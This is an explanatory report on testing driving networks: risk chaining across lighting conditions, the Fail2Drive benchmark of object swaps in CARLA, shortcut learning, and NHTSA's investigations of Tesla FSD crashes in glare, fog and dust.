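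In a hypothetical example, a car is either centred in its lane or near the edge. At each step, its network classifies one image as "centred" or "edge". The controller drives straight on if the result is "centred" and steers sideways if it is "edge". If the network misclassifies the image, a centred car moves to the edge and a car at the edge leaves the lane.

The tester begins by counting errors in recorded images.

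| Wrong reports | Car centred | Car near the edge |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | 10% | 10% |
| Dark | 10% | 50% |

The tester next combines these rates with the controller's rules. In bright light, a centred car has a 90% chance of staying centred and a 10% chance of moving to the edge. A car at the edge has a 90% chance of returning to the centre and a 10% chance of leaving the lane. In the dark, a car at the edge has only a 50% chance of returning.

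The last step chains the conditions. Suppose a centred car takes one step in bright light and one in the dark. After the bright step, the car has a 10% chance of being at the edge, and from there a 50% chance of leaving the lane in the dark, so the risk is 0.10 × 0.50 = 5%. With the dark step first, the risk is 0.10 × 0.10 = 1%, because a car at the edge has only a 10% chance of leaving the lane in bright light. The order matters because the network's error rate is highest at the edge in the dark. A tester who pooled equal numbers of bright and dark images would assume a 30% error rate at the edge and calculate a 3% risk for either order.

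Watson and colleagues write the result for each stretch of driving as a pair (*A*, *b*). The matrix *A* contains the probabilities of moving between the safe positions, and *b* contains the probability of failure from each starting position. Two stretches combine as

(A₁, b₁) followed by (A₂, b₂) = (A₁A₂, b₁ + A₁b₂)

The second part adds failures in the first stretch to failures in the second, given where the car was at the end of the first. The tester computes each pair once and can then combine the pairs into drives of any length.

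A bound on the risk also holds when the order of the lighting conditions is unknown. If the invented car has at most a 10% chance of being at the edge, one step in either light has at most a 5% chance of causing a failure. A car that is still in its lane after that step again has at most a 10% chance of being at the edge, so the risk over *k* steps in any order is at most 1 − 0.95ᵏ, or 40% for ten steps. The exact figure for a car that starts centred and takes ten dark steps is about 36%.

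Watson and colleagues applied the method to TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway. The network estimated the heading correctly in 91% of bright images and 54% of dark ones. The table gives the calculated risk of straying too far from the centreline over two stretches of 20 steps, for an aircraft that very probably starts in the middle, pointing straight ahead.

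| First stretch, second stretch | Risk |
|---|---|
| Bright, bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, dark | 55.1% |
| Pooled error rates | 30.7% |

The pooled figure is ten times too high for an aircraft that taxis only in bright light and far too low for one that taxis only in the dark. When the order of bright and dark stretches is unknown, the guaranteed bound is 30.6% for one stretch and 84% for five, which is too high to be of much use.

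The method requires someone to name the conditions in advance, and it treats all dark images of the same position as equivalent. It also treats errors in successive images as independent, but a reflection that causes an error in one image will probably still be there in the next. In the invented example, two dark steps carry a risk of 5% if the errors are independent, but up to 10% if they always occur together.

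For an end-to-end network that does not output a position, a tester could instead count how often it steers left, right or straight ahead from each position in each condition, and chain those frequencies in the same way.

### Counting the situations in a test

All of these methods leave combinations untested, and a developer needs to know which ones. *Situation coverage* lists the possible situations in a grid, then marks and counts those that a test has included. The 16 environments in Mallak and Maalouf's detailed results are 17% of the 96 combinations. They include the rural summer day, five of the eight environments that differ from it in one parameter, seven of the 24 that differ in two, three of the 34 that differ in three, and none of the 29 that differ in four or five. Some of the missing combinations, such as snow in summer, hardly matter.

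*Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) proposes such grids for camera faults. It lists 22 factors in five groups: manufacturing, ageing, use, environment and interaction with the rest of the vehicle. Each factor has two or three states. A scratch on the lens, for example, can be insignificant, tolerable or bad enough to impair detection. After experts remove impossible combinations, the grids have 72, 36, 108, 12 and 24 rows. Each row becomes part of a safety requirement, for instance that the vehicle must detect pedestrians at a crossing 50 metres ahead with the lens in that state. The paper reports no test results, and its expert judgements are only illustrative.

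The grids combine factors only within a group. Scratches are in the use group and low light is in the environment group, so no row contains a scratched lens at night, although a scratch may matter most when headlights shine into the lens. Combining all five grids would include that case but produce about 81 million rows.

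## Tests that swap objects and context cues on the same route

The tests described so far mostly vary light, weather and the state of the camera. A network can also respond to which objects are in the scene, and a tester can check this by replacing an object while leaving the road and traffic unchanged. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, April 2026) is a benchmark that does this in closed loop. It mostly changes which objects are on the road and where they are, whereas navdream restyles the whole image without moving anything.

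### A hundred pairs of routes

Fail2Drive has 200 routes, averaging 219 metres, in one large CARLA town. They form 100 pairs, and both routes in a pair have the same location, road and traffic. The *familiar route* contains a standard CARLA situation or an empty road. The *shifted route* changes one thing. For example, a deer may cross the road instead of a pedestrian. The changes fall into 17 new scenario classes in four categories.

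| Category | Correct response | Examples of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | an action that training rarely showed | a blocked road, pedestrians walking in the lane |
| Steering around things | pass the obstacle | unfamiliar obstacles, roadworks with parts missing, a car parked at an odd angle |
| Braking for things | slow down or stop | animals, partly covered stop signs, a braking car without brake lights |
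| Irrelevant objects | drive on | roadworks beside the road, a picture of a child on a bus stop |

In some scenario classes, the familiar version of a route removes the hazard entirely. For example, the familiar version of a blocked road is the same road with nothing on it. A network that passes on the empty road and fails on the blocked one can drive the road, but its lower score reflects both the harder task and its unfamiliarity. Replacing a pedestrian with an animal is a closer comparison because the car has to brake in both versions.

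The researchers also ran a rule-based expert program that reads the simulator's true state. It succeeded on 97.0% of the familiar routes and 95.3% of the shifted ones. Because the researchers had extended its rules to cover the new scenarios, these results don't measure how well it generalises, but they show that nearly all the routes have a safe solution.

### Driving score, success rate and harmonic mean

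Fail2Drive takes its two main scores from Jia, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Bench2Drive*. The *success rate* is the share of routes on which the car reaches its destination in time without breaking a rule. The *driving score* gives partial credit:

driving score = (1/n) Σᵢ Rᵢ · Πⱼ pᵢⱼ

Rᵢ is the percentage of route *i* that the car completes, and each infraction *j* multiplies it by a penalty factor pᵢⱼ. The factor for running a red light is 0.7. A car that completes 90% of a route scores 90 with no infractions, 63 after running one red light and 44.1 after running two.

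Gerstenecker and colleagues combine the two scores in a harmonic mean:

harmonic mean = 2 · DS · SR / (DS + SR)

The harmonic mean of the driving score and success rate lies closer to the lower of the two, and it is zero if the car never succeeds. SimLingo, a vision-language network, had a driving score of 71.7 and a success rate of 55.0% on the shifted routes, which gives a harmonic mean of 62.2. Its harmonic mean on the familiar routes was 80.9. Fail2Drive reports this 18.7-point fall as 23.1% because it divides the fall by the harmonic mean on the familiar routes, as *BLUE* (2026) explains.

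### How far the scores fell

Gerstenecker and colleagues tested seven learned models, running each with three random seeds.

| Model | Input | Success rate, familiar → shifted | Harmonic mean, familiar → shifted | Relative fall in harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | one camera | 39.1% → 31.4% | 30.3 → 27.5 | 9.1% |
| UniAD | six cameras | 36.3% → 27.6% | 41.2 → 33.9 | 17.6% |
| Orion | six cameras | 52.0% → 46.0% | 52.5 → 48.5 | 7.7% |
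| HiP-AD | six cameras | 70.7% → 56.7% | 72.4 → 61.5 | 15.1% |
| SimLingo | one camera | 79.3% → 55.0% | 80.9 → 62.2 | 23.1% |
| TransFuser++ | camera and lidar | 78.5% → 61.1% | 80.8 → 67.5 | 16.5% |
| PlanT 2.0 | object list from the simulator | 85.0% → 58.0% | 86.4 → 64.8 | 25.0% |

The success rate fell by 22.8% on average, which is about 15 percentage points. The harmonic mean fell by 16.3%.

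Percentage changes mean little for the weakest models because their scores start so low. UniAD's harmonic mean for steering around obstacles rose by 84%, but only from about 7 to 13. The analysis by category therefore uses the four models that scored above 70 on the familiar routes.

| Fall in harmonic mean | Behaviour | Steering around things | Braking for things | Irrelevant objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
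| HiP-AD | 46.6% | 27.1% | 5.6% | rose 4.1% |
| SimLingo | 64.2% | 32.2% | 9.0% | 5.9% |
| TransFuser++ | 43.9% | 30.6% | 7.8% | 2.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | 59.7% | 44.4% | 6.2% | 13.7% |
| Average | 53.6% | 33.6% | 7.2% | 4.4% |

The 53.6% for behaviour is the hardest figure to interpret, because three of the four behaviour classes compare a hazard with an empty road and the fourth adds a pedestrian to roadworks. The 33.6% for steering is better evidence that unfamiliar objects cause failures, since the familiar steering routes already contain an obstacle to pass. Those familiar routes were also hard, with harmonic means of only about 56 to 68.

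Although the fall for irrelevant objects was small, some of the driving was odd. SimLingo and PlanT 2.0 drove about 10% slower on those shifted routes. When roadworks stood outside the lane, SimLingo slowed and prepared to change lanes but usually carried on, while PlanT 2.0 swerved fully even though there was nothing in its lane to avoid.

### Roadworks with parts missing

A construction site in CARLA is a large warning sign with traffic cones behind it. Both block the lane, and both can act as context cues because they always appeared together in training when the expert changed lanes. Fail2Drive removes or replaces one part at a time.

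| Change | Model | Harmonic mean, familiar → shifted |
|---|---|---|
| Warning sign removed | TransFuser++ | 33.15 → 0.00 |
| Warning sign removed | SimLingo | 75.74 → 56.12 |
| Cones removed, sign left standing | PlanT 2.0 | 100.00 → 0.00 |

Testers need to describe the same scene differently for each model. For PlanT 2.0 they would record whether there are cones, and for TransFuser++ whether there is a sign. They would need neither detail for a planner that simply avoids anything solid in its lane.

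Gerstenecker and colleagues suggest that TransFuser++ has learned the pattern that a standard construction site makes in the lidar data. They infer this because performance fell less for SimLingo, which does not use lidar, but the two networks also differ in many other ways. Removing the sign from the lidar data while leaving it in the camera image would be a more direct test.

These results also rest on few runs. With 100 pairs and 17 classes, a class has about six pairs on average, and the roadworks class splits its pairs among its variants. A fall from 100 to 0 is too large for chance to explain in a simulator this repeatable, but the fall from 33 to 0 is weaker evidence because that network already failed most of the time.

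### Obstacles in plain view

The roadworks are missing familiar parts, whereas another class fills the lane with objects the models have never had to avoid. These objects are large and clearly visible to both camera and lidar. TransFuser++ reached a harmonic mean of 22.78, and the other three models scored between 11 and 12. In one example, the obstacle stands out in TransFuser++'s lidar data, but the network draws no box around it.

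Many of these objects come from the same source as CARLA's standard ones, so an unfamiliar graphics style is an unlikely explanation. The models seem to have learned to avoid particular arrangements of cones, signs and vehicles rather than whatever occupies the lane.

A network can also detect an obstacle and still hit it. In the class with a fully blocked road, trucks, vans or hay bales cover every lane for 60 seconds, and the car only has to wait. In one run, TransFuser++ correctly marked a vehicle ahead but planned to continue at full speed. Its harmonic mean in this class fell by 26.7%, the smallest fall of the four, while PlanT 2.0's fell by 69.5%, the largest.

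Pedestrians walking along the lane caused a different error. SimLingo can generate text descriptions of its driving, and these often mentioned following a car or cyclist that wasn't there. It slowed down somewhat but collided in 87% of cases, and its harmonic mean fell from 98.50 to 19.68. The familiar route was an empty road, so the comparison cannot show how SimLingo would have handled a slow car in the same place. However, the mistaken descriptions suggest that it was applying a response learned from vehicles.

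### What the wall shows

One class of tests puts a wall across the whole road. In four of the five cases, the wall has a photograph of a road on it, and in the fifth it is plain brick. The harmonic mean of all four models fell from around 100 to 0.

In some runs, the networks probably mistook the photograph for a real road. SimLingo planned a path along the road in one picture and identified a car in it. In another run, however, it treated the wall as an obstacle and tried to change lanes around it, but this also ended in a collision.

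The scores don't isolate the effect of the photograph, because the familiar route has no wall and the test adds the wall and the photograph together. A harmonic mean of zero also means that no run succeeded, including those with the brick wall. Measuring the photograph's effect would require testing a plain wall and one with the photograph at the same spot, using a network that stops for the plain wall.

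TransFuser++ also failed, even though its lidar measures the distance to the wall whatever is printed on it. PlanT 2.0 receives no image, so the photograph could not have affected it. The safest reading is that none of the four models had learned to stop and wait at a barrier across the whole road, and that the photograph made the task harder for at least one of them.

### Animals, ordinary cars and altered stop signs

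The models performed much better when they only had to brake. HiP-AD and TransFuser++ were more likely to respond correctly to animals with long, upright legs, such as deer and zebras, and often ignored or misclassified pigs and crocodiles. HiP-AD sometimes placed a pedestrian bounding box around an animal's legs.

In another scenario class, a vehicle crosses a junction even though the automated car has the right of way. Standard CARLA uses only emergency vehicles for this. When Gerstenecker and colleagues substituted an ordinary car, SimLingo and PlanT 2.0 collided noticeably more often, although a vehicle on a collision course requires the same response with or without a siren.

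Three of the four models drove as before when stop signs were covered with stickers, snow and other textures. One of these, PlanT 2.0, could not have detected the change because it receives each stop sign as a box marking where to stop. Of the three networks that use sensors, then, two were unaffected. The third, SimLingo, still recognised the signs but stopped too far before the line, which CARLA penalises, and its rate of stop-sign violations rose from 6% to 33%.

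HiP-AD and TransFuser++ tolerated snow on a sign, which suggests that not every change in texture disrupts an end-to-end network. Both then hit a solid object in the middle of the lane.

### A planner that sees no images

PlanT 2.0 is a privileged planner, but unlike the rule-based expert, it learned by imitation. It receives a list of boxes with their classes, positions, orientations and speeds, plus a simple map, the route and the speed limit. Its harmonic mean still fell further than any other model's, and poor vision cannot explain the drop because the model is given the objects directly.

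In *PlanT 2.0*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) edited the list of objects given to their planner and watched how the planned path changed. They moved a construction site to the opposite lane and then to the roadside, and the planner still swerved as if the site were in its own lane. When they removed the cones, it planned a path straight into the warning sign.

Two other experiments changed ordinary quantities:

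| Quantity changed | What the planner did |
|---|---|
| Heading, while waiting to pass an obstacle | At a turn of about 10 to 15 degrees, it planned to drive on into oncoming traffic |
| Distance to a parked car pulling out | It slowed correctly down to 6 metres, then planned to drive at 36 km/h |

The expert program that produced the training data began to turn only when the oncoming lane was clear. The road was therefore always clear in the recordings once the car had turned, and the planner learned to use its own heading as a signal to proceed. The parked car had always pulled out before the expert came within 6 metres of it, so the training data contained no examples of it pulling out later. Headings and distances are easy to vary in a logical scenario, and a sweep that extended beyond the values in the training data would have found both failures.

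Some of PlanT 2.0's failures may have occurred simply because the obstacles were missing from its input list of objects. The 2025 version listed static objects only if they belonged to construction sites, and pedestrians only while they were moving. If the Fail2Drive tests kept these rules, pedestrians who paused in the lane would have dropped off the list, and the wall might never have been on it. The planner did swerve around a mailbox on the centre line in Fail2Drive, so the list evidently included at least some other static objects. This explanation doesn't apply to the result for missing cones, because the warning sign belongs to a construction site and was on the list.

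### Missing values and missing axes

A logical scenario can fail to cover a situation in two ways. It has a *missing value* if it includes the relevant parameter but the tester never sets it to the value that causes trouble, and a *missing axis* if it has no such parameter. The usual scenario has a missing axis for the stop signs covered in snow, since nothing in it describes the surface of a sign. It has a missing value for the ordinary car at the junction, because the type of road user is a standard traffic parameter and the tester has only set it to "emergency vehicle".

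Judging by their descriptions, 13 of the 17 Fail2Drive classes change only which objects are present, where they are and how they are arranged. Three change only how something looks: the covered stop signs, the dark brake lights and the printed pictures on roadside objects. The remaining class, the wall, changes both. Most of the benchmark could therefore be described in logical scenarios.

The Fail2Drive software supports the case for logical scenarios. In CARLA's standard scenario, the parked car that blocks the lane is always in the same position. Gerstenecker and colleagues turned the vehicle model, position and orientation into parameters, and did the same for the parts of a construction site. These changes require more varied values but no new theory of testing.

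It also explains why such omissions from the training data go unnoticed. CARLA benchmarks usually test networks in the same scenarios that produced the training data, so values missing from training are also missing from the test. Varying speeds and gaps around CARLA's standard roadworks would have revealed few problems with PlanT 2.0.

Values for object type are hard to choose because object types, unlike speeds, have no order. The smoothness assumption therefore does not apply to them, and a network that brakes for a deer may drive into a pig. If the networks respond to the shape of an animal's legs, the useful parameter is leg shape, which no catalogue of road users contains.

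The number of layouts also grows quickly. If a construction site has one sign and six cones, and each can be present or absent, there are 128 layouts. Pairwise coverage would need only a few of them. But if a single cone is enough to make the planner swerve, the planner fails only when all six are missing, and a pairwise suite may never include that layout. With a single parameter for whether any cones are present, the tester would find the failure in two runs, but the tester has to guess which grouping matters to the network.

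For a network that uses cameras, changing an object also changes how the scene looks. A pig differs from a pedestrian in height, shape, colour and gait, so a test that swaps one for the other cannot show which difference mattered. PlanT 2.0 shows that layout alone can cause failures, but it does not show how much layout contributes to SimLingo's failures.

### Shortcuts and causal confusion

Researchers have long known that networks trained by imitation can learn to rely on the wrong cues. In *shortcut learning*, a network relies on a pattern that gives the right answer in the training data for the wrong reason. In *causal confusion*, it treats something that merely accompanies the driver's action as the cause of that action.

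*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example. A camera records the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network trained on these images can predict braking very well from the light. On the road it doesn't brake for a pedestrian, because the light comes on only after braking has begun. A second network, trained with the dashboard covered, has to predict braking from the pedestrian instead, and it drives well.

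Giving a network more information can therefore make it drive worse. De Haan and colleagues reproduce a comparison, made in a photorealistic video game, between a network that received the car's past positions and one that did not.

| | With past positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on recorded driving (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Human interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

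The network with more information predicted the human driver better but had almost twice as many collisions. A shortcut is hard to spot in recorded data because the misleading pattern holds there too.

De Haan and colleagues use the notation of causal inference to describe the problem. Imitation learns p(*a* | *x*), the probability that the driver takes action *a* when the scene contains *x*. Driving safely in new situations requires p(*a* | do(*x*)), the probability of that action when somebody sets *x* by hand. If the recorded drivers changed lanes at every site with cones, the first probability is 1. If a tester puts the cones on the pavement, a good driver stays in lane, so the second can be close to 0.

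More recordings of the same kind cannot show which possible causes of a manoeuvre are the true ones. With *n* possible causes, there are 2ⁿ possible sets of true ones, and several may fit the data equally well. De Haan and colleagues trained one network that could work with any of these sets, then found the right set by letting the network act or by asking an expert what to do in selected situations. Fail2Drive applies the same principle to testing, since removing a cone by hand breaks the link between that cue and the manoeuvre.

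Developers have tried many remedies for shortcut learning. According to *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025), ChauffeurNet's developers hid the car's past motion at random while training the driving network, and later systems were trained with a privileged planner or in reconstructed scenes. A car's own speed can be a similar shortcut, so the developers of PlanT 2.0 left it out of the input. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) still describes shortcut learning in end-to-end driving as an open challenge.

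### Newer networks and added rules

TFv6 (a successor to TransFuser++) and BridgeDrive now score far higher than the seven models on the familiar routes, but they lose a similar share of their scores on the shifted ones. Adding software that checks the network's plans reduces the loss.

| System | Harmonic mean, familiar → shifted | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|
| TFv6 | 91.7 → 74.8 | 18.4% |
| TFv6 with safety rules | 89.4 → 80.6 | 9.8% |
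| BridgeDrive | 93.3 → 78.3 | 16.1% |
| BridgeDrive with AutoAgent0 | 93.5 → 85.5 | 8.6% |

The safety rules come from *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026). The most important one brakes for any solid object on the planned path, even if only the radar detects it and no program can identify it. When TFv6 accelerated towards a wall with a road printed on it, this rule overrode its command. TFv6 also receives the radar data, so its input already contained the information it needed.

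The rule calculates a safe stopping distance from speeds and the gap to the object. These traffic parameters are enough to prevent many of the collisions, although they cannot predict which objects TFv6 would have hit without the rule. With the rule, collisions with static parts of the scene fell from 15.0% to 7.7% of the shifted routes, but the car drove too slowly on 92.0% of them, up from 72.3%.

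*AutoAgent0* (2026) also plans a way out when it rejects the network's path. Steering around obstacles is still its main weakness, because in tight spaces it often stops to avoid a collision and then can't find a way past.

The highest scores come from Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), whose *ROSE-Drive* combines driving networks with separate programs for tasks such as passing an obstacle. It raised BridgeDrive's success rate, averaged over familiar and shifted routes, from 85.0% to 96.5%. But they had refined the programs on Fail2Drive routes, so this result no longer tests unfamiliar situations. An earlier version, frozen before they used those routes, raised SimLingo's average from 67.2% to 80.0%.

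Different training can improve driving on the shifted routes without extra programs. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) trained a network on situations from its own driving, shortly before an expert had to take over. The network's success rate on the shifted routes was about 11 percentage points higher than SimLingo's. It also slowed and stopped at fully blocked roads, which its training scenarios had not included. Developers may therefore not need to add every missing object to the training data.

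### From CARLA to real roads

CARLA's images are only roughly realistic, and Gerstenecker and colleagues do not claim that their results carry over directly to vehicles on the road. In the PlanT 2.0 paper, they add that some failures may be specific to CARLA's scenarios or to the expert that produced the training data.

The second caution matters more here than the quality of the graphics, because CARLA offers only a few kinds of obstacle and the expert passes them in much the same way each time. Real driving data for a commercial network include construction sites with missing signs, badly parked vans and probably some loose animals. A network trained on such data should have fewer shortcuts of this kind, so the 33.6% fall is not an estimate of how it would perform. However, cones and lane changes also occur together on real roads, so a network trained on real recordings can still learn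 to associate a manoeuvre with the wrong cue.

Gerstenecker and colleagues call robustness in CARLA a necessary step towards robustness in the real world. That is reasonable for networks trained in CARLA. But a network trained on real images might fail in CARLA only because the simulator's graphics differ from its training images, and it could still drive well on a real road.

Fail2Drive also doesn't estimate how often a network would fail in real traffic. Its shifted situations were chosen because they are rare, and each class has a few routes regardless of how often it occurs. For example, four of the 100 pairs involve a wall with a road printed on it, which a driver may never encounter.

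## Crashes of deployed vehicles in glare, fog and dust

Crashes on public roads involve real cameras and real weather, so they can show whether the effects found in simulators also occur outside them. The most relevant public investigation concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which relies entirely on cameras to detect its surroundings. Despite its name, FSD is a driver-assistance system. It steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver has to watch the road constantly and remains responsible.

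NHTSA, the American road safety agency, opened the investigation on 17 October 2024. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes that happened after a car using FSD entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One car hit and killed a pedestrian, and another crash caused an injury. According to Fortune (2024), the pedestrian died in Rimrock, Arizona, in November 2023, and the car was a 2021 Model Y.

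On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case from a preliminary evaluation to an engineering analysis. According to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, this stage involves deeper technical testing and comparisons with other manufacturers, and is usually the last before NHTSA closes a case or pushes for a recall. By then the agency had counted nine crashes, still with one death and one injury. The investigation covered an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles.

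### Software that should notice poor visibility

In mid-2021, Tesla began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone. It also introduced a degradation detection system, software meant to detect when the cameras can no longer see well enough and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) concludes that in the crashes reviewed, this software failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no warning until immediately before the crash.

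The alleged defect has become narrower. In NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), it was FSD's failure to detect poor visibility or respond appropriately to it. Since March 2026, it has been a failure to detect the degraded state and warn the driver. Tesla could fix that with earlier warnings, even if FSD still didn't brake for a car in fog. A recall might therefore make supervised driving safer without changing how the network drives.

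Tesla started work on an update to the detection software on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. It might not have prevented them, since an earlier warning helps only a driver who has time to react. NHTSA does not explain why the update would have made no difference in the other six.

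### Losing the car ahead

Tesla's responses also revealed more crashes in similar conditions, where the warning again came too late or not at all. NHTSA found that in each of these crashes, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead in its path or had never detected it.

Following another vehicle is one of the most ordinary logical scenarios. Engineers would usually describe it by the speeds of the two cars, the gap between them and how hard the car in front brakes. This description omits visibility, which can decide the outcome. In an invented example, a car travelling at 100 km/h approaches a stopped car, starts to brake half a second after detecting it, and slows at 7.5 m/s². It needs about 65 metres to stop.

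| Distance at which the system detects the stopped car | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 150 m | stops about 85 m short |
| 65 m | only just stops |
| 40 m | hits it at about 70 km/h |
| never | hits it at 100 km/h |

The speeds and the stopped car's position are the same in every row. A sweep in clear air would produce only the first row. Speed still matters in fog. A car that detects the obstacle at 40 metres could stop from about 76 km/h, so a system that detected the fog and slowed down enough would avoid the crash.

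NHTSA's summaries give no speeds, gaps or detection distances for the real crashes, so outsiders cannot repeat this calculation for them. The agency also selected the crashes because visibility was poor, so the conditions they share are not evidence of a cause. Poor visibility is still the most likely explanation, because FSD routinely follows other cars in clear weather and lost track of them in conditions that, according to NHTSA, significantly degrade its cameras. Proving this would require repeating the same approach in clear air, as in the paired simulator tests.

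It is also unclear whether the cameras failed to record the vehicles or the software failed to recognise them. According to NHTSA, Tesla told investors in April 2025 that a technique called "direct photon-counting" eliminates the degradation caused by glare. But no later processing can recover a car's edge from overexposed pixels. NHTSA has asked Tesla whether the technique would have improved detection in each crash, and the answers could help distinguish crashes in which the camera signal was degraded from those in which the software misread a clear signal.

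### Detection distance as a parameter

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 numbered requests, published as *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). In one, it asks for FSD's maximum detection and classification distances and how accurately FSD measures relative speed. Tesla has to give each figure for clear and well-lit conditions, fog, smoke, and glare or direct sunlight. Where a condition varies in severity, NHTSA also asks for the values that describe it, such as fog density or visibility range.

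NHTSA is in effect asking for the missing factor as a parameter. With the answers, an engineer could replace the invented distances in the table with real ones and calculate the highest safe speed for each density of fog. NHTSA identified these factors from crashes, and published standards already list them as perception disturbances.

The request includes smoke but not dust, although dust was among the conditions in the first four crashes. It does not cover combinations of conditions, such as low sun in fog. Nor does it specify the object, although a camera should detect a truck from further away than a pedestrian. It also assumes that the system detects and classifies objects. For an end-to-end network that outputs only a path, a tester could instead measure the distance at which the car begins to brake.

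In another request, NHTSA asks how long the system takes to recognise an obscured view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how long after the alert FSD switches itself off. At 100 km/h, a car travels 28 metres each second. The agency also asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. The colour of a warning may affect whether a supervised car stops in time, even though it is not part of the traffic or the scenery.

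Tesla could justify leaving dense fog out of its tests if fog were outside FSD's operational design domain. In 2024, NHTSA noted that drivers might not know they are responsible for choosing that domain. The 2026 letter lists public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asks whether they are accurate. One is Tesla's claim that FSD works anywhere it is available, "not just on one highway at noon in July in perfect conditions", which a sweep at midday in dry weather could not support.

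The investigation was still open in early December 2026, and NHTSA had not announced a recall. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026), dated 6 August, gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of the requests, including the one for details of each crash. The deadline for the detection distances remained 12 August. Tesla's answers do not appear to be public. Electrek reports that NHTSA typically completes an engineering analysis within 18 months, which would mean by about September 2027.

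### Red lights at one junction

In October 2025, NHTSA opened a separate inquiry into cars that broke traffic laws while using FSD. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) counts 58 incidents, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. The count had risen to 80 by December, according to Electrek (2026).

The most common problems were driving through red lights and moving into oncoming lanes. In six reported crashes, a car using FSD entered a junction against a red light and collided with other vehicles. At least some of the cars had apparently stopped completely first, so they would have passed a test that ended when they stopped.

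Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland. NHTSA learned this partly from the state's police and transport authority, and says the problem "may be repeatable". If 25 red-light failures fell at random on 100,000 equally busy junctions, the chance that any two would share a junction would be about 0.3%. Real junctions differ in traffic, and one Tesla owner who passes the same lights every day could account for several reports, but a local cause seems likely.

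A logical scenario for a red light might list the approach speed, the distance to the stop line and the timing of the lights. The same values must occur at many junctions where FSD waits correctly, so something else about the Joppa junction probably matters. It could be the position of the signals, in which case the scenario is missing a value for road geometry, or a misleading cue, such as a green light for another lane. NHTSA does not identify the cause.

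NHTSA understands that Tesla has since acted to address the problem at this junction, but does not describe what Tesla did. If Tesla changed only how FSD behaves in Joppa, FSD could still fail at other junctions with the same feature.

### Braking on an empty road

A third investigation, which NHTSA opened in February 2022, concerned cars that braked for no visible reason. It covered 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from 2021 and 2022, whose drivers were using FSD, the simpler Autopilot or adaptive cruise control. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), dated 29 June, counts about 25,900 incidents after removing duplicates. The cars typically lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds, which ranges from gentle braking at 1.5 m/s² to something close to emergency braking.

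NHTSA announced on 2 July that it had closed the case, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). The agency had found no collisions. The cars stayed in their lanes and did not stop completely, and drivers typically overrode the braking with the accelerator. After Tesla updated the software in early 2022, new reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. NHTSA cited the low demonstrated hazard and added that closing the case did not rule out a defect.

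Many drivers reported that the braking happened on faster roads in sunny weather, with shadows on the road. They saw no vehicle ahead in their lane, so the speed and distance of a car in front cannot explain the braking. Shadows are a plausible cause, but the complaints are not enough to show that they caused it, because sunny days are common and drivers report only what they notice. NHTSA could decide that the hazard was low without determining the cause.

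NHTSA also found that some of the behaviour in Tesla's data matched the switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone. Tesla made that switch years before it introduced its end-to-end network, so sensitivity to appearance is not unique to end-to-end driving.

Reducing needless braking can make a system more likely to fail to brake for a real obstacle. Suppose a system brakes when its confidence that something is in the lane exceeds a threshold. A shadow produces a confidence of 0.3, a car in fog 0.4 and a car in clear air 0.95. With a threshold of 0.25, the system brakes for all three. Raising the threshold to 0.5 stops the braking for shadows, but the system also stops braking for the car in fog. A developer who tested only in clear air would see less needless braking but not the failure in fog.

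In its July letter, NHTSA asks Tesla to list updates since April 2023 that reduced false braking related to poor visibility, and to describe any trade-offs, including changes in how often the system misses a real hazard.

### What the crash reports leave out

Nine crashes are too few to estimate a crash rate precisely, even if the distance driven were known. If crashes occur independently, a count of nine is compatible with a long-run average of about 4 to 17 crashes over the same amount of driving.

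The bigger problem is that nobody has published how far cars using FSD have driven in glare, fog or dust. Suppose such conditions make up 1% of FSD's mileage. If the nine crashes were out of 900 in all conditions, the crash rate in poor visibility would be the same as in other conditions. If they were out of 90, it would be about 11 times as high. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage by driving mode, but not by visibility, so even a complete answer would not show how far the cars drove in poor visibility.

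The count is probably incomplete. Tesla told NHTSA that it could not identify all the relevant crashes uniformly because of limitations in its data and labelling, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. NHTSA is also examining six more recent incidents that may be related. In 2024, the agency asked about crashes in which FSD had been active at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash began. The 2026 letter shortens this to 15 seconds, which could exclude a crash in which the driver had taken over 20 seconds earlier.

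Tesla had similar trouble searching its records for the traffic-law inquiry. According to Asianet Newsable, keyword searches returned many records unrelated to any violation. Employees had to check the remaining 8,313 records by hand, at about 300 a day, so Tesla could not count the violations quickly.

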